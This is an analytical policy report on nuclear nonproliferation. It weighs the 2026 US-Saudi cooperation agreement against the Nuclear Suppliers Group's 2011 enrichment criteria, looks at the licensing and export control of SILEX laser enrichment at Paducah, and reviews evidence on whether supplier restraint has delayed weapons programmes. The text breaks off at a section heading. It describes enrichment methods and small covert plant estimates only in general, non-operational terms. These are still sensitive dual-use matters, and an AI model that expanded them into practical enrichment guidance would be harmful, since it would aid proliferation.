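On 23 July, the day after the announcement, Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement does not mention the accords, but White House officials still insist on the condition. AGSI reports that Saudi officials have avoided arguing about it while they wait for the review to end. So the agreement could take legal effect while the president holds back the exports it permits.

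### The criteria one by one

| 2011 requirement | Saudi Arabia in December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| In the NPT and complying | Member, with no evidence of a violation | Yes, on public evidence |
| No serious safeguards problem | Slow to accept full inspections, but no known breach | Yes, on public evidence |
| Follows the guidelines and has reported effective export controls | No declaration, and incomplete controls | No |
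| Agreement on peaceful use, permanent safeguards and resale | US law requires all three terms | Yes, once in force |
| Physical protection to an agreed standard | US law requires adequate security | Yes, on paper |
| IAEA safety standards and conventions | The US Energy Department promises high standards | Possible before any sale |
| Additional Protocol or an alternative | Protocol refused, extra inspections at covered sites | Disputed, probably not |
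| No enrichment above 20% | Limit of 5%, or 20% after a second study | Yes |
| Black-box delivery | Reported, but not in the public text | Unclear |
| Consultation with other members | Due before transfers begin | Not yet due |

The agreement breaks the 2011 rules more clearly on export controls than on the Additional Protocol, where critics have concentrated. The administration told Congress in an unclassified assessment that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations", so the country can hardly have reported effective controls to the Security Council. It also has not formally declared that it follows the guidelines. The guidelines allow a substitute for the Protocol but not for the export-control criterion.

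The United States could try to use that substitute by arguing that the bilateral agreement is "appropriate", involves the IAEA and will have the approval of the agency's board. But the substitute applies only while a Protocol is "pending", and Saudi Arabia has refused one. De Klerk also reads the exception as meant only for Argentina and Brazil. The administration's assessment for Congress does not address the conflict with the guidelines.

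The physical-protection entry is the most generous in the table. Yemen's Houthi movement has attacked Saudi infrastructure, and an American-built plant would be a valuable target whatever security standard the two governments agreed on.

### Permission is not a transfer

The guidelines set conditions under which suppliers should not "authorise" the transfer of a plant or its technology, and the agreement authorises neither. If the agreement takes effect in December 2026, the first study should end around December 2028, a few weeks before Trump leaves office, so his successor would probably decide on a plant. By then Saudi Arabia could have adopted a Protocol, passed an export-control law and declared that it follows the guidelines, in which case a sale might comply with the rules. The study could also recommend against a plant. Wright has said there is "no reason in the near term" to bring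 enrichment to a country without a reactor.

A breach could happen earlier, during the study. The Arms Control Association warns that information about enrichment technology could leak while experts from both countries work together. If American engineers explained how to make a centrifuge, they would be transferring the knowledge that the black-box rule is meant to protect.

The reported ten-year clause raises a different problem. A plant that Saudi Arabia designed and built without imports would involve no supplier, so the guidelines would not apply to it. The bilateral inspections probably would not apply either, because they cover only joint activities.

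Signing the agreement has weakened the rules even without a transfer, because the next supplier that wants to sell enrichment technology to a country without a Protocol can cite the American example. This is the main complaint in the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026), which contrasts the deal with the years of American diplomacy behind the 2011 text.

### The case for the agreement and the case against

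The administration argues that American involvement is the best safeguard, because an American supplier would have staff on the site and a say over what happens there. Without the deal, Washington might have neither. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also cites exports, jobs and a closer partnership with the kingdom as benefits. Saudi Arabia has agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", a list that should favour American firms, and the reactors would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

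The commercial argument is weaker for enrichment than for reactors. A Saudi enrichment plant would compete with the American companies that hope to sell the kingdom fuel. The United States already struggles to enrich enough uranium for itself, and US law bars imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028. No American company has sold India a reactor since the 2008 exemption, although its supporters made similar promises.

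Supporters also say that critics are holding Saudi Arabia to an unusual standard. That is true of a ban on both enrichment and reprocessing, which appears in only two of the 26 such agreements the United States has in force, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan. But the Protocol is a usual requirement. Menton notes that the United States has asked its partners for one since George W. Bush's presidency, and that only Argentina and Brazil lack it.

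The critics' main evidence about intentions comes from Saudi leaders. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would "follow suit as soon as possible". In 2023 he said on American television, "If they get one, we have to get one" (Al-Monitor (2026)). The administration replies that Saudi Arabia has repeatedly reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The two positions are compatible, since the threat depends on what Iran does. But a government that thinks it might one day need a bomb quickly has an obvious reason to want an enrichment plant, and Saudi Arabia's economic reasons for wanting one are weak. It runs no reactors, and a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called its known uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine.

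The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, once shared these worries. When he was a senator, he and Markey wrote a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept an Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing, but it did not pass.

### Would Russia or China have sold the plant?

Another supplier would very likely have sold Saudi Arabia reactors. Its state nuclear company has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean firms to bid for the first two. The administration has a point about reactors when it complains, in a report to Congress quoted by PBS, that competitors have "capitalized on" American indecision.

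There is much less evidence that anyone would have sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology. Russia and China have both worked with Saudi Arabia on nuclear energy, and a Chinese company has helped it look for uranium, but neither has supplied it with an enrichment plant. Menton finds that neither has shown much interest in selling such technology. Russia's state company Rosatom has a commercial reason not to, because it prefers to sell reactors with fuel contracts that last as long as the reactor. Both governments also accepted the 2011 rules. China has stretched the group's rules to sell reactors to Pakistan, so it might do so again, but that precedent involves reactors rather than enrichment technology.

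Saudi Arabia would have had few other suppliers to choose from. *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that only a handful of companies and governments operate at each stage of the fuel cycle. The most worrying alternative is Pakistan, which has centrifuges and is outside the group. According to JINSA, a Washington think tank, the nuclear analyst David Albright thinks American cooperation might be better than a Saudi programme with a partner like Pakistan. JINSA finds him too optimistic.

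Saudi Arabia may have been waiting for a better American offer and so never pressed Russia or China for a plant. Even so, a decade of Saudi interest with no known seller does little to support the idea that refusing was pointless.

The administration does have a better argument. Saudi Arabia would not agree to give up enrichment, so if the United States had insisted, it might have lost the reactor contracts and the inspections that come with them. But all American 123 agreements require US consent before a partner enriches material supplied under them, and they do not usually describe how the partner might get that consent. As a middle course, Washington could have signed an agreement like that and kept its veto.

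### The Emirati promise and the Korean request

The United Arab Emirates accepted much stricter terms in its 2009 agreement with the United States. It gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and it adopted the Additional Protocol. Americans came to call this the "gold standard". The agreement lets the Emirates renegotiate if the United States gives another state in the Middle East better terms.

*Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, warns that the Saudi agreement could give the Emirates grounds to use that clause. This is a prediction by critics, and the Emirates have so far made no such request. The clause shows how a concession to one buyer can spread to another, in this case because the United States allowed for it in writing.

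Iran has long objected to restrictions that other NPT members without nuclear weapons do not face. Trump has suggested that he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. Iranian negotiators can now ask why Saudi Arabia might have an enrichment plant much sooner, and without an Additional Protocol.

South Korea's request is further along. Its agreement with the United States lets it enrich uranium to below 20% if a joint high-level commission approves, but Washington long opposed using that option. Trump reversed this policy in November 2025, and the two governments are now negotiating the scope of a Korean enrichment programme. Menton reports that Washington is now open to reprocessing as well.

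South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in 1975, but now it is mainly asking the United States for consent. The programme will not include American enrichment technology, so the United States could approve it without making a transfer that the 2011 rules cover. If a foreign company sold South Korea centrifuges, that company's government would still have to apply the rules.

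## Can export controls keep up with laser enrichment?

On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, that would be the world's first to enrich uranium commercially with lasers. All commercial enrichment plants now running use gas centrifuges, and suppliers have had decades to learn which centrifuge parts to watch. The Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote rules for laser plants long before anyone was ready to build one at full scale. But those rules cover only exports, and a country might develop a laser plant on its own.

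### Sorting isotopes with light

Centrifuges separate uranium isotopes by weight, while laser enrichment relies on the slightly different wavelengths of light that uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb. A precisely tuned laser therefore gives energy mainly to the uranium-235, which then behaves differently enough for other equipment to separate it.

In the atomic method, operators heat uranium metal until it becomes a vapour. Lasers then knock an electron off the uranium-235 atoms, and an electric field pulls the charged atoms onto a collector. The molecular method uses uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. A laser excites the molecules that contain uranium-235 and changes how they move in a stream of gas. The Paducah plant would use an Australian molecular process called SILEX. According to *SILEX*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, each pass enriches the gas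 only modestly, so operators have to repeat the process.

Inspectors look for secret enrichment plants partly by their size, their demand for electricity and the parts their builders buy. CSIS warns that a laser plant could pass for an ordinary industrial building, and that much of its equipment has civilian uses. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* cites a 2016 estimate that a plant smaller than a basketball court could make enough weapons-grade uranium for at least one bomb a year. The estimate appears to come from Snyder's *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (2016), which modelled an ideal plant, so a real one would probably be bigger.

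The worry that laser enrichment plants would be harder to detect because they use less electricity is less well supported. Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* predicts only a modest saving over centrifuges, and the NRC expected an earlier SILEX plant to use about as much power as a centrifuge plant. Centrifuge plants already use so little power that they are hard to find by their power use, so a small further saving would not make detection much harder.

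### From abandoned programmes to Paducah

At least 27 countries have worked on laser enrichment since the 1970s, according to a count by *The Economist* quoted in Law in Action's *Lasers for Nuclear Weapons*. Most gave up, largely because they could produce only tiny batches. The American programme lasted 27 years and cost more than $2 billion before the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a private company the government had created, dropped it in 1999. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment tells this history in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016).

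USEC also partnered with Silex Systems, the Australian company that invented SILEX. Bringing the process to the United States required a 123 agreement that allowed the American and Australian governments to share "Restricted Data", the American legal category for secret nuclear know-how. The State Department assessed the proliferation risk in 1999 and supported the transfer. Under NRC rules, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see the classified details.

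In 2003 USEC decided that SILEX was too expensive and turned to centrifuges. General Electric acquired the rights in 2006 and later brought in Hitachi. Their joint company, Global Laser Enrichment, received an NRC licence on 25 September 2012 for a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, but never built it. World Nuclear News' *GLE submits full application for laser enrichment facility licence* gives poor market conditions as the reason. Silex Systems now owns 51% of Global Laser Enrichment, and the Canadian uranium company Cameco owns the rest.

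The company ran a large-scale test at Wilmington in 2025 and concluded that the process was ready for commercial use. It had already applied for a licence for a new plant at Paducah, where an old gaseous diffusion plant left large stocks of depleted uranium. The new plant would recover usable uranium from these stocks and also make reactor fuel.

The NRC took 16 months to review the application, half the usual time. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the licence allows up to 6 million separative work units (SWU) a year and enrichment up to 8%. American reactors use about 13 million SWU a year, so the plant could supply almost half of that. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Laser Enrichment to build a facility in Paducah* (2026) puts the planned investment at $1.76 billion. Lee (2026), in *The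 US Finally Has a New Uranium Enrichment Plant on the Way*, gives 2030 as the starting date. The company has not yet made its final investment decision, and it did not use a licence it held before.

### Who should judge the risk?

In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, petitioned the NRC to require every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence to assess the proliferation risks of its plant. Francis Slakey, who filed the petition, argued in an article with Linda Cohen that savings for consumers would not outweigh the risk. Slakey said that even if SILEX captured the whole American market, it would cut a household's electricity bill by at most $1.85 a month.

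Global Laser Enrichment's parent company had commissioned an outside review but did not publish it. According to Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012), Acton said the review was seven pages long, including three pages of reviewers' biographies. The review found that a commercial SILEX plant would pose no greater risk than a centrifuge plant, and the company itself judged the process to be well beyond the ability of any country aspiring to nuclear weapons.

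The NRC licensed the Wilmington plant while the petition was still pending, then rejected the petition in May 2013. The NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) gives the reasons. The first is that a company has no access to intelligence and so cannot write a useful assessment. The State Department and other agencies can, and they had already assessed SILEX in 1999. The NRC saw its own job as preventing theft of material and secrets from the plants it licenses.

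The NRC was right about companies, but the APS had also suggested that NRC staff could review each assessment with other agencies, which would have brought in the missing intelligence. And the 1999 assessment supported a decision to bring an unproven process into the United States, ten years before anyone applied to build a commercial plant with it. A commercial plant raises the further question of what other countries will do if the plant makes money.

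The NRC answered that the Wilmington plant would be easy to detect. The site would cover nearly 100 acres and the main building about 600,000 square feet, and the NRC expected the plant to leave distinctive traces in the environment. This missed Acton's point, which was about a much smaller plant built in secret. Acton noted that Khan's plant of 3,000 centrifuges was less than a hundredth of the size of a modern commercial one. Likewise, a plant with a thousandth of Paducah's capacity could make enough material for about one simple bomb a year.

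The NRC wrote that whether a licence would tempt other countries to try laser enrichment was "not a consideration" in licensing. It doubted that a licence would necessarily have that effect, since a government also needs money, expertise and political will. It conceded that refusing a licence might send the technology to another country. According to *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013), the commissioners also told their staff to periodically review the rules for technologies the NRC had not licensed before.

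The petition had drawn nearly 2,400 submissions in support and two letters against, but most of the supporting messages were identical emails. Acton's objection carries more weight. *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, in The National Interest, reports his complaint that nobody in the US government was doing a thorough analysis. He was not necessarily against SILEX, and thought an analysis might find that its benefits outweighed its risks. After the 2025 test, CSIS was still calling for a comprehensive public assessment. The best answer to the dispute was probably for the State Department to write one and publish an unclassified version before the NRC decided.

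Experts also disagree about how hard SILEX would be to copy. NTI thinks a secret programme would still need rare expertise and that many states would struggle to get powerful lasers. CSIS rules out terrorists but worries about technically advanced states such as Iran. Acton worried that a commercial operator would have to keep its secrets for decades, and that another country might meanwhile reach the same result on its own. The many failed attempts at laser enrichment suggest that copying it would be hard, but most of those programmes were trying to make fuel at a competitive price, which a weapons programme doesn't need to do. South Africa's enrichment plant was costly and inefficient, but it made enough uranium for six bombs.

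### Two secret laser projects

South Korea and Iran both experimented with laser enrichment without telling the IAEA. In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists at its state nuclear research institute had used the atomic method in 2000. They produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, some of it at 77%. The government said it had not known about the experiments. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern that November but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council, because the quantities were small and the work had apparently stopped.

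Iran admitted in October 2003 that it, too, had a laser programme. It had bought equipment abroad and run tests with undeclared uranium at a pilot plant, which it took apart in May 2003.

Neither project came close to producing enough for a bomb. But inspectors did not find South Korea's experiments at the time, even though the country was under full-scope safeguards. South Korea disclosed them six months after its Additional Protocol took effect, while it was preparing the wider declaration that the Protocol requires. Laser work may involve little uranium and no large building, so for this work the duty to declare research could matter more than counting material at known plants.

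### Rules for a plant nobody has built

The group's trigger list has a section on laser enrichment plants. It covers both the atomic and molecular methods, and includes laser systems especially designed or prepared for the purpose. CSIS urges export-control groups to address laser separation explicitly, but the suppliers already did so in the 1990s.

Lasers that were not designed for enrichment are harder to control. The dual-use list covers several kinds, defined by measurements such as wavelength and power, but factories, hospitals and laboratories buy powerful lasers too. As the technology improves, an unchanged limit may come to cover ordinary products or miss new types that would work just as well for enrichment. Tightening the limit gives licensing officers more harmless orders to check, and every change has to go through the group's slow consensus procedure.

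Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016) reports that Snyder wanted regulators to focus on lasers that can enrich uranium to weapons grade. In later slides for the National Academies, he still favoured better export controls but questioned how effective current efforts could be against this technology.

In the 2011 rules, the black-box rule in paragraph 7(b) covers only methods proven on a significant scale by the end of 2008, and SILEX was not one of them. Paragraph 7(c) covers unproven methods. It allows companies or countries to develop such a method together, but the black-box terms apply to exports of the resulting plants and equipment "no later than prior to the deployment of a prototype". The IAEA circular defines a prototype as a system that operators run to confirm whether a process is viable for large-scale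 separation.

The 2025 test at Wilmington fits that definition closely, because it was meant to show that SILEX could work commercially. On that reading, a supplier already has to apply black-box terms to any SILEX plant it exports to a country without nuclear weapons, years before the first commercial plant opens. This is unusually early for an export rule. The trigger list did not cover gas centrifuges in detail until 1984, almost a decade after Khan took the designs to Pakistan.

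Paragraph 7(c) does less to control knowledge. During early research, while partners are still working out how a process should operate, the black-box terms may not yet apply, although the six criteria for any enrichment transfer do. Partners may also keep sharing the know-how later under paragraph 7(d). Global Laser Enrichment, which has Australian and Canadian owners, appears to qualify as the kind of joint enterprise that 7(d) allows. American secrecy law therefore restrains SILEX more tightly than the guidelines do. One commenter on the APS petition also doubted that a black box would suit laser plants as well as it suits centrifuges, which remains untested because nobody has exported a laser plant.

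### What a working plant would tell other countries

In a 2009 letter to the NRC, a group of experts warned that if the United States embraced laser enrichment, other states would be "strongly encouraged to follow this lead" (reported in Common Dreams 2009). Snyder similarly argues that because gaseous diffusion and centrifuges both spread, we should expect laser enrichment to spread if the first commercial plant succeeds.

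Khan's network spread centrifuges through stolen designs and smuggled parts, which secrecy and export controls can make harder to get. Argentina, however, built its diffusion plant largely from published theory and its own experiments. Controls could slow such work by restricting equipment, but they could not take away the knowledge that the method worked.

A profitable plant at Paducah would provide the same kind of knowledge about lasers, even if no designs leaked. A government that dropped its laser programme in the 1990s would learn that the obstacles could be overcome. It would also have a better excuse for starting again, because it could describe the work as an investment in cheaper fuel. The effect would probably be small in countries with neither a laser industry nor an interest in enrichment, and larger in countries with both, especially if suppliers have refused them a centrifuge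 plant.

The imitation visible so far is in the United States, where a second company, LIS Technologies, plans to spend $1.38 billion on a laser enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to ANS's *LIS Technologies to invest $1.38B in Oak Ridge*. If the Paducah plant loses money or never opens, foreign interest may fade as it did before.

The suppliers wrote their rules for exporting laser plants early enough. They are less well prepared for a country that builds its own plant with general-purpose lasers, and inspectors have had no commercial laser plant where they could learn what to look for. The United States could help by opening the planned laser plant at Paducah to the IAEA, though as a nuclear-weapon state it has no duty to do so. The group is due to review its rules on enrichment exports in 2028, two years before the plant's planned start.

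## Has supplier restraint slowed the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while about thirty run nuclear power reactors. It is hard to establish how much of that gap comes from suppliers withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology. With so few cases, reclassifying one country can change a statistical result, and no one can observe what would have happened if suppliers had sold to everyone. Suppliers also refuse the buyers they most suspect of wanting weapons. If refused countries then seek weapons more often than others, the refusals may have provoked them, or the suppliers' suspicions may have been correct.

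Stewart argues that the suppliers' group became a working regime only in the 1990s. The main statistical studies use data that end in 2000, so they cover only about eight years of the full rules. They also measure what happens when a country gets nuclear help, and readers have to infer from that what withholding it achieves.

### What sensitive help is worth

The strongest evidence that withholding matters comes from political scientist Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), which studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. The paper counted a country as having received sensitive help if another state had given it weapons-grade material or helped it with bomb design or an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Of the twelve countries that received such help, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, compared with six of the other 144.

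Kroenig then used a hazard model, which estimates the yearly chance that a country without the bomb will get it. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, sensitive help multiplied that chance by about eight. Among the 18 countries with a weapons programme, it multiplied the chance by 4.4. If such a country had a 2% yearly chance without help, it would have almost 9% with it.

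These estimates are very uncertain. The standard errors Kroenig reports imply a 95% range of roughly 2 to 28 for the first multiplier and 1.1 to 17 for the second. Removing China, Israel or Pakistan from the data did not change his conclusion, but nine successes are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

Selection is the more serious objection. Kroenig's companion article, *Exporting the Bomb*, found that suppliers give sensitive help for strategic reasons, such as when they share an enemy with the recipient. A country with a dangerous enemy already has a reason to want a bomb. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar countries that got no help, and the estimated effect grew to more than thirteenfold. But he could match countries only on factors in his data, such as income and rivalry, and not on their determination to build a bomb. The comparison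 among countries with weapons programmes partly accounts for determination, so the smaller figure of 4.4 is probably the better guide.

Kroenig's list of recipients also provides indirect evidence that the group's members kept to their policy. The suppliers listed up to 1980 include France, West Germany and Italy. The only countries that first received help after 1980 were Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea, and their suppliers were China and Pakistan, which were not members at the time. However, the list covers only help from governments, so it misses much of what private firms and individuals sold.

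### Do reactors spread the bomb too?

Suppliers have assumed that they can sell reactors fairly safely if they withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, challenged that assumption with a dataset of more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for training scientists or supplying research reactors. If he is right, the group's focus on enrichment and reprocessing is misplaced, or at least too narrow.

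Fuhrmann's article drew published responses from Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*. It has its own selection problem. Fuhrmann found in other work that suppliers favour their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if the suppliers are democracies, other democracies, so the countries that sign many agreements are unusual to begin with.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, used a narrower measure than Fuhrmann, which was whether a country had a power reactor running or under construction. He pointed out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed nuclear power agreements without ever starting to build a power reactor. The two measures give different answers, and Miller's own results depend on what he counts as a nuclear energy program.

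| Country's situation, 1954–2000 | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year |
|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% |
| Neither | 0.20% |

The first figure represents one country, Argentina, and the third represents four. Scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. Once Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity, countries with a reactor running or under construction had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that did pursue weapons, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without.

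Miller acknowledges that his tests might miss a modest effect, but they are still fairly good evidence against a large one. They also support the group's practice of treating reactors differently from reprocessing plants. They don't settle Fuhrmann's claim about training and research, because Miller counted countries that had only research reactors as having no energy programme.

### Could refused countries do it themselves?

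Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks suppliers can no longer control the technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in a summary of this history that 13 of the 20 succeeded without outside help (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*). Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives the number as 14.

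According to Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build an enrichment plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million.

Kemp makes a strong case about whether countries can build centrifuges but a weaker one about how soon they would have a bomb. A country with a few working centrifuges still has much to do before it can run thousands of them in a plant for months. Iran had designs and several hundred complete centrifuges from Khan's network by the early 1990s, but it did not run them on an industrial scale until the 2000s. Iran Watch's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* reports that often more than 20% of them failed in a year. Iraq began work on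 centrifuges in 1987 and, even with German help, tested its first one only shortly before the war of January 1991, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008).

Kemp accepts part of this. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. He added that technology barriers can worsen such internal weaknesses. Jenkins notes that Kemp wants to keep export controls because they force a country to spend time solving problems on its own and limit how good its centrifuges can be.

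Kemp and Kroenig disagree less than their titles suggest, because a country may be able to build a bomb without help but still be much more likely to succeed with help.

Export controls may no longer work against North Korea. Kemp and Joshua Pollack concluded that it could probably make key centrifuge parts itself, and Pollack said controls and sanctions had probably reached their "limit of effectiveness". The Institute for Science and International Security disagreed, pointing to restricted goods that North Korea had recently imported from China (Space Daily's *US think tank disputes NKorea nuclear progress report*). If North Korea needs those imports, controls can still work, provided that China enforces them.

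### Why later programmes took longer

Bomb programmes became slower as the technology grew older, though they should have become quicker if technology were the main obstacle. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 projects that a country's leaders had clearly committed to. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about 17 years.

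Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, mainly blames bad management for the failure of later weapons programmes. He argues that scientists build bombs efficiently when their government lets them make the technical decisions, and that many later programmes were under rulers who would not. Inspectors found much of the centrifuge plant that Libya had bought from Khan still in packing crates. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s without producing any highly enriched uranium. A lack of money doesn't explain the failures, because the countries that failed were richer per person, on average, than those that succeeded.

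Hymans gives export controls little credit, since controls and inspections were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown began in the 1970s. He is right about controls on dual-use goods, but suppliers began withholding whole plants in the mid-1970s, just when the slowdown began. Two of his seven early successes, China and Israel, had received the kind of help that suppliers later withheld, and India's first device depended on a Canadian reactor. Early programmes were therefore fast partly because suppliers were generous, so his comparison cannot separate the effect of worse management from that of scarcer help.

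### Competition and sanctions

Refusing a sale achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere. Eliza Gheorghe and other scholars argue that competition between suppliers makes the spread of weapons more likely because it sets off what Miller calls a "race to the bottom" in export standards. Argentina's choice of a West German reactor over a cheaper Canadian offer with tighter safeguards is consistent with this argument. If competition is the main danger, an agreement among suppliers should help less when the leading powers compete for the same buyers instead of cooperating.

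Counting only the cases where imposed sanctions worked may understate their effect. Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions deters vulnerable governments from starting a weapons programme. The governments that do start one are mostly those willing to endure sanctions, so sanctions tend to look useless once imposed. Pakistan, which had much less to lose than South Korea, fits this pattern.

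Miller's later work connects this argument to reactor sales. When he wrote, 11 of the 12 countries that made fuel for the most common type of reactor belonged to the suppliers' group, as did all five main reactor exporters. A country that buys its reactors and fuel from group members gives them a way to punish it. Selling reactors may therefore have made it easier to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology. This deterrent effect is hard to confirm, because a government that sanctions have deterred looks the same as one that never wanted a bomb.

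### Other reasons why few states have the bomb

Four other explanations compete with supplier restraint, and each has at least one awkward case.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier restraint | Refused countries give up or slow down | South Korea | Libya, which found a seller and still failed |
| Alliances | Protected countries abstain until they doubt the protection | South Korea, which began its programme after American troop cuts | Britain and France, which built bombs inside NATO |
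| The NPT norm | Members abstain even after others break the rule | No rush to build after North Korea's 2006 test | Iraq and Libya, which ran secret programmes as members |
| Weak demand | Countries that could build a bomb do not try | Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges and stopped there | Pakistan |
| Poor management | Countries fail even with designs and parts | Libya | North Korea |

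Statistics help only a little in choosing between them. In Kroenig's main model, an alliance with a nuclear power cuts a country's chance of getting the bomb to about a sixth of what it would otherwise be. But the result is only weakly significant, and the effect is weaker among countries that already have a programme, which would make sense if alliances mostly stop governments from starting one.

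The norm and weak demand are especially hard to tell apart. Hymans combines them, arguing that governments see little military use for nuclear weapons and think badly of those that build them. Separating the two would require a country that clearly wanted a bomb for its security, faced no serious punishment and still held back because of its promise, and there is no obvious example.

Comparing countries in pairs is more useful. Japan bought a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s and has never built a weapon, while South Africa was refused reactor fuel, had no ally that it trusted to defend it, and built six bombs. Whether suppliers sell to a country therefore does not by itself determine whether it builds a bomb. Pakistan and Libya both used Khan's centrifuge designs, but only Pakistan succeeded, because it could make them work. Most of the successes of restraint come from cases like South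 Korea, where suppliers refused to sell at the same time as an indispensable ally threatened to withdraw support, so it is impossible to say which did more.

South Korea is negotiating with the United States over an enrichment programme of its own, which could soon provide a clearer test of whether the alliance or the lack of technology has kept it from building a bomb. If it gets the plant and still builds no bomb while the alliance holds, that would suggest the alliance mattered more. If it then moves towards a weapon although neither the alliance nor the threat from North Korea has changed, the suppliers of the 1970s were right to worry about the plant itself.

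### How much time did restraint buy?

No study directly measures how long supplier restraint has delayed nuclear weapons programmes, but the record supports a rough range. Programmes before 1970 took seven years on average, which is a reasonable starting point. American estimates from the early years of the centrifuge were similar, at about five, six and a half or eight years to a bomb by that route, depending on how industrialised the country was (National Security Archive).

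| Programme | Years taken | Years beyond seven |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 to 1994 | 13 | 6 |
| Average of the three successes begun after 1970 | 17 | 10 |
| Pakistan, 1972 to 1990 | 18 | 11 |

The Iraqi figure is hypothetical, because the 1991 war stopped the programme. The IAEA later judged that 1994 was the earliest Iraq could have built a bomb with its own material, and Hymans thinks even that date is too early. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, and an earlier date would shorten the delay.

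Later programmes therefore took roughly six to 11 years longer than the early ones, from all causes combined. If supplier restraint caused between a quarter and a half of this delay, it added between 1.5 years (a quarter of six) and 5.5 years (half of 11), or about two to five years. The fractions are a judgement. A quarter seems a fair minimum because even Kemp accepts that controls slow a country down, and more than half is hard to defend given how badly several of the programmes were run. At the extremes, restraint added nothing if management explains the whole delay, and 11 years if restraint does.

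This range applies to countries that keep trying after a refusal. A refusal can help end the programme of a country as dependent on its suppliers as South Korea, but it could cause almost no delay for a competent government that builds simple centrifuges from parts made at home.

Restraint also raises costs, though it is harder to say by how much. The billion dollars Iraq spent was about fifty times Kemp's price for a small centrifuge plant. But Iraq wasted much of that money and was also trying several other enrichment methods, including lasers and chemical separation, so the difference doesn't show how much export controls added to its costs.

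Supplier restraint can either increase or reduce the warning that other governments get of a weapons program. A government that asks to buy a reprocessing plant reveals its interest, and one that orders parts abroad leaves a trail that intelligence agencies can follow, as Khan's buyers did. But a government that expects a refusal may stop asking and build in secret. In 1983 the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq", partly because it assumed that Iraq would need a foreign reactor first. North Korea began building a reactor in 1980, but the United States did not recognise until 1984 that it was well suited to making plutonium for weapons.

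*Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, similarly concluded that export controls could not completely block the spread of weapons but could "buy valuable time" for other measures. Whether a few years' delay matters depends on how governments use it. In Iraq, war and inspections ended the nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. The United States eased its pressure on Pakistan after 1979, and Pakistan used the time to finish its weapon.

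## Does restraint violate the right to peaceful nuclear technology?

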